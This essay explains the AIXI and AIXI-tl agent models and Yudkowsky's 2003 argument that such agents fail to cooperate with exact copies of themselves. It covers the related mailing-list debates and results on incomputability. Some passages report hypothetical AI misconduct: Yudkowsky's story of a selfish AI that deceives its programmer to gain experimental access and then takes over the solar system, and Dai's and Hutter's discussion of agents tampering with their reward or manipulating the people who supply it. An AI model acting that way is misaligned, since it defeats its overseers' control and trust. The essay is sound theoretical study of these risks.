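# Universal-induction agents and copies of themselves: the clone-cooperation challenge to AIXI

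## What does a universal-induction agent assume about itself and the world?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that begins with no knowledge of its surroundings, learns about them from experience, and chooses actions to maximize its expected reward. Marcus Hutter (2007) built it from two older theories in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which first circulated as a technical report in January 2003. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction predicts data from an unknown source, and sequential decision theory picks the best actions when the probabilities are known. No computer can run AIXI. Hutter offers it as a definition of the problem of artificial intelligence, and adds a computable version called AIXI-tl.

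AIXI and AIXI-tl can both be called universal-induction agents, meaning that they predict with a weighted mixture of all computable hypotheses, giving simpler ones more weight, and act on those predictions. In 2003 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that each would fail to cooperate with an exact copy of itself for reward, a test that a person could pass. Whether he was right depends on which programs count as hypotheses, what those programs can read, and where the agent's own choice enters the calculation.

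### Solomonoff's prior

Suppose an unknown source has produced a string of bits. What comes next? Solomonoff's answer uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Feed it a random program, tossing a fair coin for each bit, and look at what it prints. The prior probability of a string $x$ is the probability that the printout begins with $x$:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

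Here $U(p)=x*$ means that the machine $U$, running program $p$, prints output that starts with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. Each extra bit halves the chance that the coin produces a given program, so a program of length $L$ has weight $2^{-L}$.

In a simplified example, the data are 01010101 and only two programs reproduce them. The first is 10 bits long and prints 01 over and over. The second is 20 bits long and prints 01010101 followed by only 1s. Their weights are $2^{-10}$ and $2^{-20}$, a ratio of 1,024 to 1. The first program predicts a 0 next and the second a 1, so the mixture gives 0 a probability of 1024/1025, or about 99.9 per cent. If the next bit is a 1, the first program is eliminated and the second alone determines all later predictions. The real prior includes infinitely many programs, but learning still consists only of this elimination and reweighting.

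Solomonoff proved that the predictions of $\xi$ converge to those of the true distribution $\mu$. The expected squared difference between the probabilities that $\xi$ and $\mu$ assign to the next bit, summed over the entire infinite sequence, is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$ up to an additive constant, where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $\mu$. For a source with a 100-bit description, that is about 35. Because this sum is finite, the error must approach zero. The theorem requires only that $\mu$ be computable, so the predictor doesn't need to know $\mu$.

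### The AIXI formula

Solomonoff's predictor is a spectator, since its guesses do not change what comes next. AIXI acts. In cycle $k$ it outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. This goes on until a final cycle $m$. The hypotheses are now programs $q$ that take in actions and print percepts. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the agent in one line:

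$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\ldots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\ldots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds $2^{-\ell(q)}$ for every environment program $q$ that prints exactly the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$ when given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. Actions and percepts before cycle $k$ are fixed, so the sum excludes any program that gets a past percept wrong, which is how AIXI learns. The square brackets contain the total reward from the present cycle to the end.

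The alternating sums and maxima represent the agent's planning, which works backwards from the end of its life. For each history that might have occurred by the last cycle, the agent finds the action with the highest weighted reward. It then averages over the percepts that could precede that action, finds the best action for the cycle before, and continues back to the present, where the arg max gives the action to perform.

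The alternation matters because a later action may depend on an earlier percept. Suppose the agent has two buttons and two presses left, and two programs remain consistent with its observations. A 3-bit program gives a reward of 1 for the left button and nothing for the right. A 5-bit program gives a reward of 3 for the right button and nothing for the left. With a single press, left is worth 1/8 × 1 = 0.125 and right is worth 1/32 × 3, about 0.094. With two presses, the agent can press left first, then press left again if it receives a reward of 1 or switch to right if it receives nothing. This plan scores 1/8 × 2 + 1/32 × 3, about 0.344, whereas pressing left twice regardless scores 0.25. Starting with right and then adapting scores 0.3125, so AIXI starts with left and adapts.

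Much of the dispute about copies depends on the order of events within a cycle. The agent first writes its action, and the environment program reads that action before printing the percept. In Hutter's definition, the percept may therefore depend on the whole history, including the current action. A program that reads $a_k$ and prints it back as $o_k$ is a valid hypothesis, and because it is short, it has substantial prior weight. If the observation reports another player's move, this program amounts to the copying hypothesis, under which the other player's move always equals the agent's own move in the same round.

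Games with simultaneous moves work differently because neither player sees the other's move before choosing. Hutter represents them by withholding the agent's action from the environment until the agent has received the percept, so the percept's probability does not depend on that action. The payoff does depend on the action, so it has to arrive a cycle later. This restricts the true environment, but AIXI does not know that the restriction holds. Its mixture contains both programs that satisfy the restriction and programs that violate it, and only evidence can distinguish them.

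### AIXI-tl

The sums in the formula include infinitely many programs, some of which never finish. An algorithm can make successive guesses that eventually settle on AIXI's action, but there is no way to tell when they have settled. A version that a machine could in principle run must be bounded in some way.

Hutter first considers bounding the hypotheses by mixing only environment programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps. The resulting agent needs about $2^l$ times as much computation as brute-force planning in a single known environment, and its guarantee only covers comparisons with other agents that plan by brute force. This guarantee is weak in chess, because a brute-force player with a reasonable time limit plays badly.

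AIXI-tl bounds the policies instead. Its candidates are programs that are each a complete agent. Each reads the history and outputs an action together with a number $w$, its estimate of the reward still to come. AIXI-tl follows whichever candidate gives the highest estimate. Since a worthless program could get chosen by printing an enormous $w$, AIXI-tl admits a program only if there is a formal proof that, in every cycle and after every possible history, $w$ does not exceed the reward that the program can expect under $\xi$.

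1. Before its first action, AIXI-tl goes through all bit strings of a fixed length $l_P$ and checks whether each one encodes a valid proof that some program never overrates itself. It keeps the programs for which it finds a proof.
2. It throws out every program longer than $l$ bits.
3. It puts the rest on a clock. A program that has not answered within $t$ steps gets an arbitrary action and a rating of 0 for that cycle. Rewards in this model are never negative, so 0 cannot be an overestimate.
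4. In each cycle it runs all the remaining programs on the history so far, performs the action of the one with the highest $w$, takes in the percept and begins again.

Each cycle takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. Even for tiny programs of up to 100 bits, $2^l$ is about $10^{30}$. The search for proofs adds a one-time computation of order $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps, which is normally far larger because a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program.

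For any program of at most $l$ bits and $t$ steps per cycle that has a proof of the required kind within length $l_P$, Hutter proves that AIXI-tl's rating is at least as high as the program's in every cycle and after every history. Because the theorem compares only *claimed* rewards, AIXI-tl can pass over a program that acts very well but cannot justify a high $w$ in the time allowed. Hutter doubts that, beyond a certain complexity, a program can act well without any process of justification, but he concedes that this process may not yield a usable estimate of reward. A program may also be honest but have no short proof of its honesty, or no proof at all. Since a different program can win each cycle, every candidate must be able to continue plans that another one started.

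The bounds $t$ and $l$ apply only to the candidate policies. Each rating must still hold against the full mixture $\xi$ over all environment programs, however long or slow. Although AIXI-tl is itself a short program, it needs about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per cycle but allows its candidates only $t$, so it is not among the programs it searches.

### What the optimality results promise

Hutter argues that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", but he acknowledges that he can prove only weaker results. His report presents its central claim, that AIXI is universally optimal, as an expectation supported by arguments.

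By construction, no policy has a higher expected reward under $\xi$ than AIXI. Hutter also cites a proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Pareto optimality does not show that AIXI does well in any particular environment, and Hutter treats it only as a necessary condition for optimality.

Much stronger guarantees are impossible for any agent. In one of Hutter's examples, there are two possible worlds, and the first action determines all later rewards. In one world, action 1 leads to reward 1 forever and action 0 to reward 0 forever; in the other, the reverse is true. Whichever action an agent chooses, it will get reward 0 forever in one of the two worlds, and it doesn't know which world it is in. In another example, exactly one of $N$ actions earns a reward. The agent can only try them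 in some order, so in the worst case it makes $N-1$ errors, which is about a million with 20-bit actions. A predictor that only watches makes errors in proportion to the length of the shortest description of its source, but here the number of errors grows exponentially with that length.

AIXI's beliefs about percepts converge to the truth, but only along the history that actually happens. To choose an action, the agent also needs correct beliefs about the actions it does *not* take, and the convergence theorem doesn't cover those. Hutter calls an environment uniform if beliefs about untried actions converge along with the rest, and says that some relevant environments are not uniform. So an agent that has stopped trying some action, such as cooperating, can hold a false belief about it indefinitely.

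Variants of AIXI that mix over a narrower class of environments can do better. If some policy's average reward converges to that of a fully informed agent in every environment in the class, then the Bayesian agent's does too. Hutter lists repeated games among the classes for which such policies exist.

All this assumes that the true environment is in the hypothesis class, the set of environments to which the agent gives non-zero prior weight. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2019) explain that this assumption matters less for prediction than for action. Whatever the world is like, the mixture loses at most a fixed amount of accuracy to any given computable predictor, with the amount determined by that predictor's prior weight. But the existing optimality results for action all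 need the assumption. Without it, an agent's beliefs may oscillate forever, its probabilities may be badly calibrated, and it may get the causal structure of its world wrong even while it predicts tolerably.

If the environment contains other agents, the agent's hypothesis class must cover them too. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. Every hypothesis in AIXI's class is computable, but AIXI itself is not, so it is at least not obvious that the condition can hold when one AIXI agent interacts with another.

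### Where the agent stands

The formula assumes that the agent is separate from the environment. Each program $q$ takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$ as inputs. The maximum operators, which are outside the sum over programs, produce these actions, so none of the hypotheses contains the agent's policy. Hutter's diagram shows the same separation. The agent and the environment are two Turing machines, each with a private work tape that the other cannot read, and they are joined by two tapes that carry actions one way and percepts the other.

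A universal-induction agent assumes Cartesian separation, meaning that it and its environment are two distinct systems that affect each other only through actions and percepts. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic" and compare them to someone playing a video game, who can treat the game as a function from button presses to pixels and never has to ask where in the game his own brain is. An embedded agent can't ignore its own place in the world, because it is part of the world it models and is computed by that world, so which action it takes is one more fact about the world.

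In AIXI's formula, the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of a program does not depend on which action the agent is considering, so choosing $a_k$ gives AIXI no evidence about which world it is in until a percept comes back. AIXI also does not predict its own later actions. The maxima for cycles $k+1$ to $m$ are based on the assumption that it will keep choosing the best action, and that nobody will tamper with it and it will not break down. Physical damage can be represented only through its effect on percepts. Hutter's example is a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly flat and then stops, which is represented in the theory as zero reward from then on.

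The most important consequence for copies is that a hypothesis can contain a machine that behaves like the agent, but cannot express that this machine is running the *same computation* as the one now choosing $a_k$. If the machine's output is correlated with the agent's action, a program can represent this within the current cycle only by reading $a_k$ and making the output depend on it. AIXI therefore treats any such correlation as an effect of its action.

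In his ideas for further work, Hutter proposed an alternative version of the agent that treats its actions as random variables, gives them universal prior probabilities like everything else, and then conditions on them. Such an agent would have beliefs about what it is going to do. He did not develop the idea there. Nine years after the first report, he still listed how AIXI would interact with another AIXI as an open question. He also asked, without answering, whether AIXI has a model of itself that includes aspects of its own algorithm.

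For most tasks the separation does little harm. A maze, or a chess opponent that knows the agent only by its moves, responds only to the agent's actions, so a theory of these tasks can ignore the agent's internal workings. Demski and Garrabrant object that embedded agents face some problems different in kind from the one AIXI solves, not merely that AIXI is an idealisation nobody can run. The world is larger than an embedded agent, so it may contain copies of that agent, whose choices are correlated with the agent's own even though they never received its action through any channel.

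### The game

The standard setting for a meeting between copies is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. These are the payoffs used throughout, with the row player's reward first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets a higher payoff by defecting whatever the other player does. Defecting gives 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, each gets 1, while each would get 3 if both cooperated. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the players are exact copies of one agent. If that agent is deterministic and both copies have had the same experiences, they make the same move, so the payoffs of 5 and 0 never occur.

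## What was the clone challenge of 2003, and how was it disputed?

The twin prisoner's dilemma entered the discussion of AIXI through an argument on the AGI mailing list, where people trying to build general-purpose AI or work out its theory criticized one another's plans. Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued mainly with Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AI system called Novamente. They disagreed mostly about how much theory anyone needs before building a powerful AI. Yudkowsky turned to AIXI because Hutter had defined it completely, so nobody could defend it by promising to add a feature later.

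### What Goertzel claimed for AIXI-tl

In late 2002 Goertzel had summarised Hutter's work for the list, and Hutter's website carries part of the exchange as *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. Goertzel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, but he allowed any definition on which an intelligent system maximises some quantity while interacting with a changing environment. He argued that, on any such definition, AIXI achieves intelligence if it has unlimited computing power, and AIXI-tl is as intelligent as any program up to a certain length, give or take a constant factor and a constant amount. He concluded that creating general intelligence is basically about saving time and memory. Another member of the list thought that even the exponential amount of computation was less of an obstacle than the mathematics suggests, and estimated that human-level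 intelligence on silicon was within reach.

Goertzel said he was speaking loosely, and his version of Hutter's theorem is stronger than what Hutter proved. The theorem covers only claimed rewards, averaged over the mixture, so an agent can satisfy it and still do badly in one particular environment. A successful clone challenge would therefore refute Goertzel's version but not the theorem. It would show that AIXI-tl can get less reward than a human despite using vastly more computing time, for a reason unrelated to efficiency.

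### The conditions

Yudkowsky promised the list a problem of this kind and committed in advance to several conditions. The challenge had to be intuitively fair and physically realisable, with important real-world counterparts. The human had to win through a kind of rational reasoning that AIXI-tl could not carry out, and success would be measured only by reward.

Each condition rules out an easy win. Without fairness, anyone could beat AIXI-tl by designing a world that gives it no reward and gives every other agent a large one. Physical realisability excludes worlds that depend on uncomputable functions. It also means that the contestant has to be AIXI-tl, since nobody can build AIXI, and that any conclusion about AIXI itself is about what it would do in principle. The reasoning condition is needed because a program that simply cooperates does as well against its own copy as any human could,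 without understanding anything. Yudkowsky counted only reward because he wanted to show AIXI failing at its own job, so he set aside his other complaint, that it would be dangerous to people.

Suppose the human contestant is an upload, a human mind running as a program, and is also limited to a length of $l$ bits and $t$ steps of computation per cycle. AIXI-tl uses about $2^l$ times as much computation per cycle, so if the upload wins, it doesn't win by computing more.

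### Gödel statements

Before Yudkowsky revealed the challenge, Shane Legg, another member of the list, guessed that it might present AIXI with a series of mathematical statements, some like the one in Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and reward it for judging correctly which were true. Legg doubted his guess because it sounded too much like Roger Penrose, the physicist who holds that human mathematicians can see truths that no computer can establish.

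A Gödel statement for a formal system means, in effect, "this system does not prove this statement". If the system is consistent, the statement is true and the system cannot prove it. Yudkowsky rejected the conclusion that a human can therefore see a truth that a machine cannot. One example is *Principia Mathematica*, the early twentieth-century attempt to derive mathematics from logical axioms. A human can deduce that if the *Principia* is consistent, then its Gödel statement is true, but the *Principia* also proves this conditional. Nobody has deduced without further assumptions that the *Principia* is consistent. People believe it by induction, because no contradiction has turned up so far, and AIXI-tl can do induction too.

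He then predicted how AIXI-tl would fare in Legg's test. After the first few theorems it would probably arrive at something like the system of the *Principia*. The first time it lost reward by misjudging a Gödel statement, it would move to a more complex hypothesis, perhaps one that combined induction with deduction and counted such statements as true. In the limit it would learn the examiner's marking procedure, perfectly if that procedure fitted within the bounds $t$ and $l$, and otherwise at least as well as a human within those bounds could from similar rewards.

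Yudkowsky expected the human to do much worse. Someone who had learned to spot the self-referential construction, and had been right to call every such statement true, would keep doing so out of habit. Eventually the series would include a statement amounting to "this person will never declare this statement true", and the person would make it false by declaring it true.

His answer shows why the real challenge needed a different structure. In Legg's test, a fixed procedure outside the agent determines the right answers, whoever takes the test, and universal induction is best at learning such procedures. The human gets only the question about the human wrong. To beat AIXI-tl, Yudkowsky needed a problem in which the right answer depends on what the contestant is, and in which a human benefits from knowing what they are.

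### An exact copy as the opponent

In the challenge Yudkowsky chose, the contestant meets an exact copy of itself. Later readers on the internet forum LessWrong, where many of these arguments continued, described it as a prisoner's dilemma against a mirror image. The following version meets Yudkowsky's conditions.

1. The organisers take one contestant program, either the uploaded human or AIXI-tl, and start two copies of it on separate machines.
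2. Both copies get the same input, down to any random bits. The input includes the rules of the game and the information that the other player is a copy.
3. Each copy cooperates or defects before it learns the other's move.
4. Each copy gets its own prisoner's dilemma payoff, and only that payoff counts towards its score.

Even an entirely selfish upload can do well. It reasons that the other player is the same program with the same input, so both will think alike and make the same move. The only possible scores are then 3 each or 1 each, so it cooperates to get 3. This is the best score that two deterministic copies can both reach, and Yudkowsky held that humans could easily get it.

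Not every human would cooperate with a copy of himself. A person convinced by the standard argument for defection, that defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, will defect, and so will his copy. Yudkowsky needed only the weaker claim that a human can follow the reasoning that leads to cooperation and AIXI-tl cannot.

One reason it would be closed is that AIXI-tl uses far more computation than the programs it searches, so it cannot find its own copy among them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the upload can't run a complete simulation of itself either. In a later discussion of whether AIXI could learn about its own death by watching the destruction of its twin, a LessWrong commenter made the related point that other humans aren't in a typical person's hypothesis space either, at least at first, yet people generalise from what happens to others without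 much trouble. Instead of simulating itself, the upload uses a short argument that contains the idea "a copy of me", and it needs to know only that the two programs are identical, not what they will do.

The more serious part of the charge is that AIXI-tl has no abstract way to represent itself, which Yudkowsky compared to being unable to recognise oneself in a mirror. No environment program can refer to the process that chooses the agent's actions. AIXI-tl may receive the sentence "the other player is a copy of you" as part of its input, but it can use that sentence only to predict further percepts.

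Even if this is right, AIXI-tl won't necessarily defect. An agent that misunderstands its opponent may still cooperate for a bad reason, such as giving weight to the copying hypothesis, under which the other player's move always equals its own. Repeated play might strengthen or weaken that belief. Yudkowsky conflates a claim about what the agent can represent with a claim about how it will act, and a critic could accept the first without accepting the second.

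### "Golden correlations"

At first, Goertzel neither saw nor believed that there was a class of problems that humans could solve easily and AIXI could not solve even in principle. Yudkowsky had hedged the claim with "as far as I can tell".

Yudkowsky answered Goertzel by describing how he had found the example. He wrote that he had spotted three fundamental differences in AIXI as soon as he read Hutter's definition of an agent. He named one, which was that AIXI's decision process "can't handle Golden correlations". He had explained this term to only two other people, and he didn't define it for the list. He devised the clone challenge so that others could check the conclusion without knowing the theory. He added that the same defect causes AIXI to fail at many other problems, which would be much harder to describe.

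The example and the formula together suggest what Yudkowsky meant by a Golden correlation, though this is an inference. Two copies make matching moves because the same computation produces both, and neither move causes the other. The human treats this match as a reason to cooperate, but AIXI can treat a match within a single cycle only as an effect of its action. On this reading, a Golden correlation exists when an agent's decision is correlated with another event because of how the agent decides, without any signal passing between them. Exact copies are the clearest example. A rival who has studied the agent closely enough to predict it would be a less clear one, which fits Yudkowsky's remark about problems that are harder to describe.

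Yudkowsky also argued that if outsiders can verify a few of an expert's surprising conclusions, they have some reason to believe others whose reasoning is too long to explain in the time available. He wanted Goertzel to treat the clone challenge as one of the verified conclusions. He conceded that a human expert might mislead them, and gave the example of international politics, where he couldn't tell which experts to trust.

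This is reasonable as a general rule, but it helps Yudkowsky little here. The list had only the theory's name and one example, and people disputed whether AIXI-tl would really lose to the human in that example. An example can't give an unseen theory more support than the example itself has. Someone could also notice the problem with copies from Hutter's formula alone, without having a wider theory.

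### Testing intuitions about AI morality

Goertzel thought researchers would learn how to give an AI good morals by working with one. He thought a systematic theory might turn out to be necessary, but he wasn't sure anyone could formulate one with the knowledge of the time. He expected to find out through experiments. Legg, by Goertzel's account, was more hopeful about what mathematical theory could teach.

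Yudkowsky replied that without a theory a programmer can't tell whether he needs one, because some mistakes produce no warning. In his example, a programmer believes that all morality rests on rational self-interest and that an AI's intelligence grows at most linearly. He therefore builds a completely selfish AI, tells it that cooperation serves its interests, and punishes it whenever it behaves badly. While the AI is weak and depends on him, it cooperates for selfish reasons, exactly as his theory predicts.

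In Yudkowsky's story, every experiment up to the last stage confirms the programmer's intuitions. At some point the AI becomes clever enough to see that he is wrong to think that its intelligence grows linearly and that a selfish superintelligence gains more by trading with humans than by turning them into raw material for computers. By then it also understands deception, because explaining why selfish agents cooperate requires explaining what cooperation guards against. So it tells him a plausible theory about the enormous wealth that humans and AIs will create together, and offers to design a much better antibiotic if he lets it experiment with protein synthesis. A year later, the AI has converted the whole solar system into computing material.

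AIXI was useful to Yudkowsky because it is fully specified. When he criticised an informal design, its author could always reply that the finished system would have some extra component. For example, he had argued that reinforcement alone would not make an AI friendly to humans. By Yudkowsky's account, Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher at the University of Wisconsin, answered that Yudkowsky had forgotten about temporal credit assignment, the part of a learning algorithm that works out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward. If someone intuitively approves of AIXI and it then demonstrably fails, their intuitions are at fault.

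He proposed a wager. If he could show that Goertzel's strategy for teaching morality would lead to a silent catastrophe when practised on AIXI, and Goertzel had failed to foresee it, Goertzel would count this as a "practice loss". Goertzel would then have to accept that he wasn't yet ready to create an AI more intelligent than humans, but he could continue work on Novamente.

Goertzel answered that he hadn't thought hard about AIXI, had no time to do so that week, and was writing his messages quickly between other work. He said that what he noticed about AIXI in spare moments showed little about what his team would notice in Novamente, which they understood far better and worked on every day. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't thought very hard about AIXI either, and that this was his point. He argued that AIXI is so simple that anyone who knows how to build a mental ability should see at once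 whether AIXI has it, and he invited Goertzel to try this with any ability he had actually programmed. He also argued that a researcher who can't find the deadly structure in AIXI doesn't know how to put a safe structure into Novamente.

Goertzel is right that failing to find a flaw in an unfamiliar formalism in a few minutes is weak evidence about what a team would miss in its own system after years of work. But familiarity with a system doesn't protect against a failure that looks like success until the end, and Goertzel didn't say how his experiments would detect one.

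Goertzel agreed that AI morality is a deep and difficult problem, but he also objected that nothing Yudkowsky had published showed that it has no significant chance of going right by accident. Yudkowsky accepted this and said his conclusion came from unpublished work. In his view, a moral AI must contain a long string of critical information that can come only from existing humans or from an infeasibly exact re-creation of the conditions of human evolution, so chance would not produce it. A string of 100 bits comes up by luck about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. That arithmetic is sound for random strings, but Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether training by humans amounts to random search or is a way of transferring the string.

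The clone challenge is only indirectly relevant to all this. Yudkowsky had excluded friendliness from its conditions, so we can't infer from an AIXI-tl's loss of reward to its own copy whether it would harm its teachers. At most, the challenge shows that it was wrong to be confident that AIXI-tl could do anything a bounded human can.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky kept arguing for years, though not about the clones. In May 2003, in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) replied to a critique by Hibbard, whose first complaint was that the Singularity Institute ignored the role of politics in creating safe AI. Three years later they were still arguing about algorithms. Yudkowsky said he was pointing to a general problem with supervised learning and reinforcement, and that one can always appeal to a different algorithm that, in some unspecified way, doesn't have it. In *Re: Two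 draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) maintained that Yudkowsky had not demonstrated a general problem.

Hibbard's objection also applies to the clone challenge, although he made it about something else. Because AIXI-tl is one completely specified reinforcement learner, it is possible to prove things about it, but a failure may come from the details of its specification rather than from learning by reward as such. One such detail is the rule that environment programs receive the agent's action as an input. Extending the result to other designs requires showing that they share the feature that causes the failure.

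### Wei Dai's earlier criticism

Wei Dai attacked the separation between agent and environment before Yudkowsky did. On 24 April 2002, Hutter introduced his theory to another mailing list, claiming that his agent makes optimal decisions in any environment that follows a computable probability distribution. Dai (2002) replied the next day in *Re: decision theory papers*.

Dai began with Hutter's picture of the agent and its environment as two communicating computers. The agent presumably cares about something other than a number, so its real goals have to be in the environment, in the program that examines its actions and issues rewards. Dai questioned how that program could judge the actions of something more intelligent than itself. Unless the evaluator is as clever as the agent, the agent will find weaknesses in it and collect rewards without achieving anything, much as a drug user does.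 Dai said that assuming a sufficiently clever evaluator just moves the problem elsewhere.

Dai suggested moving the evaluation into the agent. The agent's objectives would then have to refer to the internal state of the environment, not just to the information the agent receives. People have such objectives, since they care about what happens after they die. The next step would be to find a universal decision procedure for any such set of objectives and show that it is close to optimal. He expected this to be very difficult because it requires a theory of the internal states of arbitrary programs, and hardly any such theory existed.

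Dai and Yudkowsky both object to how AIXI separates the agent from its environment. Dai objects that the agent's goals end up in the environment, while Yudkowsky objects that the agent's decision process stays outside it, where no hypothesis about the world can refer to that process. Dai's problem could not have served as Yudkowsky's challenge, because an agent that deceives its evaluator gets a high reward, which counts as a win under the 2003 rules.

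Dai later recalled that Hutter did not respond to his message, but Hutter did write about the issue elsewhere. He accepted that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, but regarded this as a problem with any superior intelligence, not with AIXI in particular. Where there are no humans to manipulate, AIXI might interfere directly with its reward signal. Hutter thought it would probably resist doing this, just as most people avoid hard drugs, because tampering is unlikely to help its long-term survival. Dai drew the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. Hutter's argument works only if tampering shortens the agent's life, so it gives an agent that can both tamper and protect itself no reason to hold back.

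### The mirror and the charge of cherry-picking

The conclusion of the 2003 argument became better known than its details. The LessWrong post *AIXI and Existential Despair* starts from the observation that a physical approximation of AIXI can't recognise itself in a mirror and is likely to take itself apart for spare parts. It treats these as mild failures and argues that, worse, such a machine would come to explain the world in purely physical terms, doubt that its decisions had any effect, and start to behave erratically.

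Hutter has an answer to the mirror claim, at least second-hand. A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI*, another LessWrong post, had talked to him about the danger that an AIXI-like robot would carelessly destroy its own hardware. As the commenter understood him, Hutter didn't expect this to be a problem in practice, because the agent can watch itself through its camera. When it writes on paper, it sees its hand move and the words appear. It will look for patterns in these observations as in any others, and so form a model of its own body. The commenter made an exception for the part of the hardware that produces and stores the actions.

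Such a model may be good enough for avoiding accidents. But it leaves out the process that produces the agent's actions, which matters in a game against a copy because both players share it. An agent could learn from its camera that it has the same arms and casing as the other machine, yet not connect that machine's next move with its own current choice.

In 2011 a LessWrong reader asked whether Yudkowsky had ever posted his planned critique of AIXI. Another reader pointed to the 2003 thread and summarised the argument there, which was that a lack of reflectivity leaves AIXI vulnerable in situations like the prisoner's dilemma. The first reader replied that this was a real problem with AIXI, but that he had been thinking of a different one, the danger that AIXI would seize control of its own reward.

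A third participant, who had read the 2003 post but didn't claim to have followed all of it, called Yudkowsky's approach amateurish. As he understood it, Yudkowsky's real reason for rejecting AIXI was a fear that it would defect against its mirror image because it wouldn't notice the symmetry. He objected to grading minds on a "cherry-picked selection of games". Besides the prisoner's dilemma, he mentioned Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it expects the player to leave a second box alone, and the hitchhiker problem, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he expects the traveller to pay him afterwards. He argued that for every game that makes some feature of a decision theory look good, such as the ability to recognise a copy of oneself, there are others in which that feature is useless or harmful.

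One reply countered that it is amateurish to *ignore* the critical edge cases of a decision theory. It added that the prisoner's dilemma is not cherry-picked, since it is practically the standard introduction to problems of cooperation.

The appeal to the game's fame does not fully answer the objection. The famous game is played between two separate people, and an agent that defects in it is following the textbook argument. AIXI has a problem only when its opponent is a copy, which is a much less familiar case. A better defence starts from the fact that in all three of the commenter's examples, somebody else's behaviour depends on how the agent makes decisions, through copying in one case and prediction in the other two. They are examples of a single type of situation, probably the one Yudkowsky meant by Golden correlations.

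That leaves the commenter's more general point, that for any agent somebody can devise a game that it loses. Yudkowsky's conditions were meant to exclude contrived traps, which are neither intuitively fair nor likely to have important counterparts in the real world. But "intuitively fair" is not precisely defined, so someone who thinks a test should depend only on what an agent does, and not on what program it is, can reject the clone challenge as unfair without saying whether AIXI-tl would pass it.

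## Can the agent represent a copy of itself?

Yudkowsky's complaint that AIXI-tl cannot represent itself includes the mathematically checkable claim that none of the agent's hypotheses exactly models a world containing the agent. This claim is nearly true of both AIXI and AIXI-tl, for different reasons. AIXI considers only computable worlds, and AIXI itself is not computable. AIXI-tl is computable, but it runs far longer than it allows any of the programs it searches to run.

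### The diagonal argument

For any program that predicts bits, there is another program whose output it always predicts wrongly. The second program runs the predictor on the bits so far, finds the bit that the predictor rates as more likely, and prints the opposite. If the predictor's first guess is 0, for example, the second program prints 1. More data doesn't help the predictor, even though the sequence follows a definite rule.

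The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this construction in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to find a formula for how strongly any body of evidence supports any hypothesis. Putnam argued that no computable formula could be ideal. Given any such formula, one can build a computable pattern by running the formula at each step and choosing the opposite of what it predicts, so the formula will never predict that pattern correctly.

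Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (first published in 2006), showed that the spoiler need only be a fixed number of bits longer than the predictor. It follows that powerful computable predictors can't be simple. Suppose a 100-bit program could learn every sequence with a description of up to 1,000 bits. Its spoiler has a description only slightly longer than 100 bits, so the program would have to learn a sequence on which it is always wrong, which is impossible. Guessing at random doesn't help much, because the spoiler can estimate the predictor's probabilities and print the less likely bit, so the predictor does no better than chance. Legg applied the same limits to agents that act for reward, since they have to predict which actions will bring it.

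Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem because no program can compute it. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) proves this with the diagonal argument. If a program could compute Solomonoff's probabilities, another program could use it to print, at every step, a bit to which the mixture gives a probability of at most one half. After $t$ bits, the mixture's probability for the whole string would be at most $2^{-t}$. But if the printing program is 100 bits long, the mixture must give every string that program prints a probability of at least $2^{-100}$. These bounds contradict each other at the 101st bit, so no program can compute the probabilities.

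Solomonoff's predictor can learn every computable sequence only because it is not itself computable, and its incomputability also excludes it from its own hypothesis class.

### How uncomputable AIXI is

In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter give a version of the argument for agents that act. They suppose that some program computes AIXI's policy and build an environment that runs this program alongside the agent. The reward is 0 while the agent's actions match the program's, and 1 in every cycle from the first mismatch onwards.

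Suppose a program could compute AIXI. An environment could then run that program and give the agent no reward until it departs from AIXI's policy, and full reward in every cycle after that. AIXI never departs from its own policy, so it gets nothing, and in time it learns to expect almost nothing from continuing. Say this environment has a prior weight of 1 in 1,000, and measure value on a scale where 1 means full reward in every future cycle. Departing is then worth at least 0.001. Once AIXI's estimate for continuing drops below 0.001, it will depart, because it always chooses the action it values more. But AIXI can't depart from its own policy, so no program can compute AIXI, whichever universal machine defines the prior.

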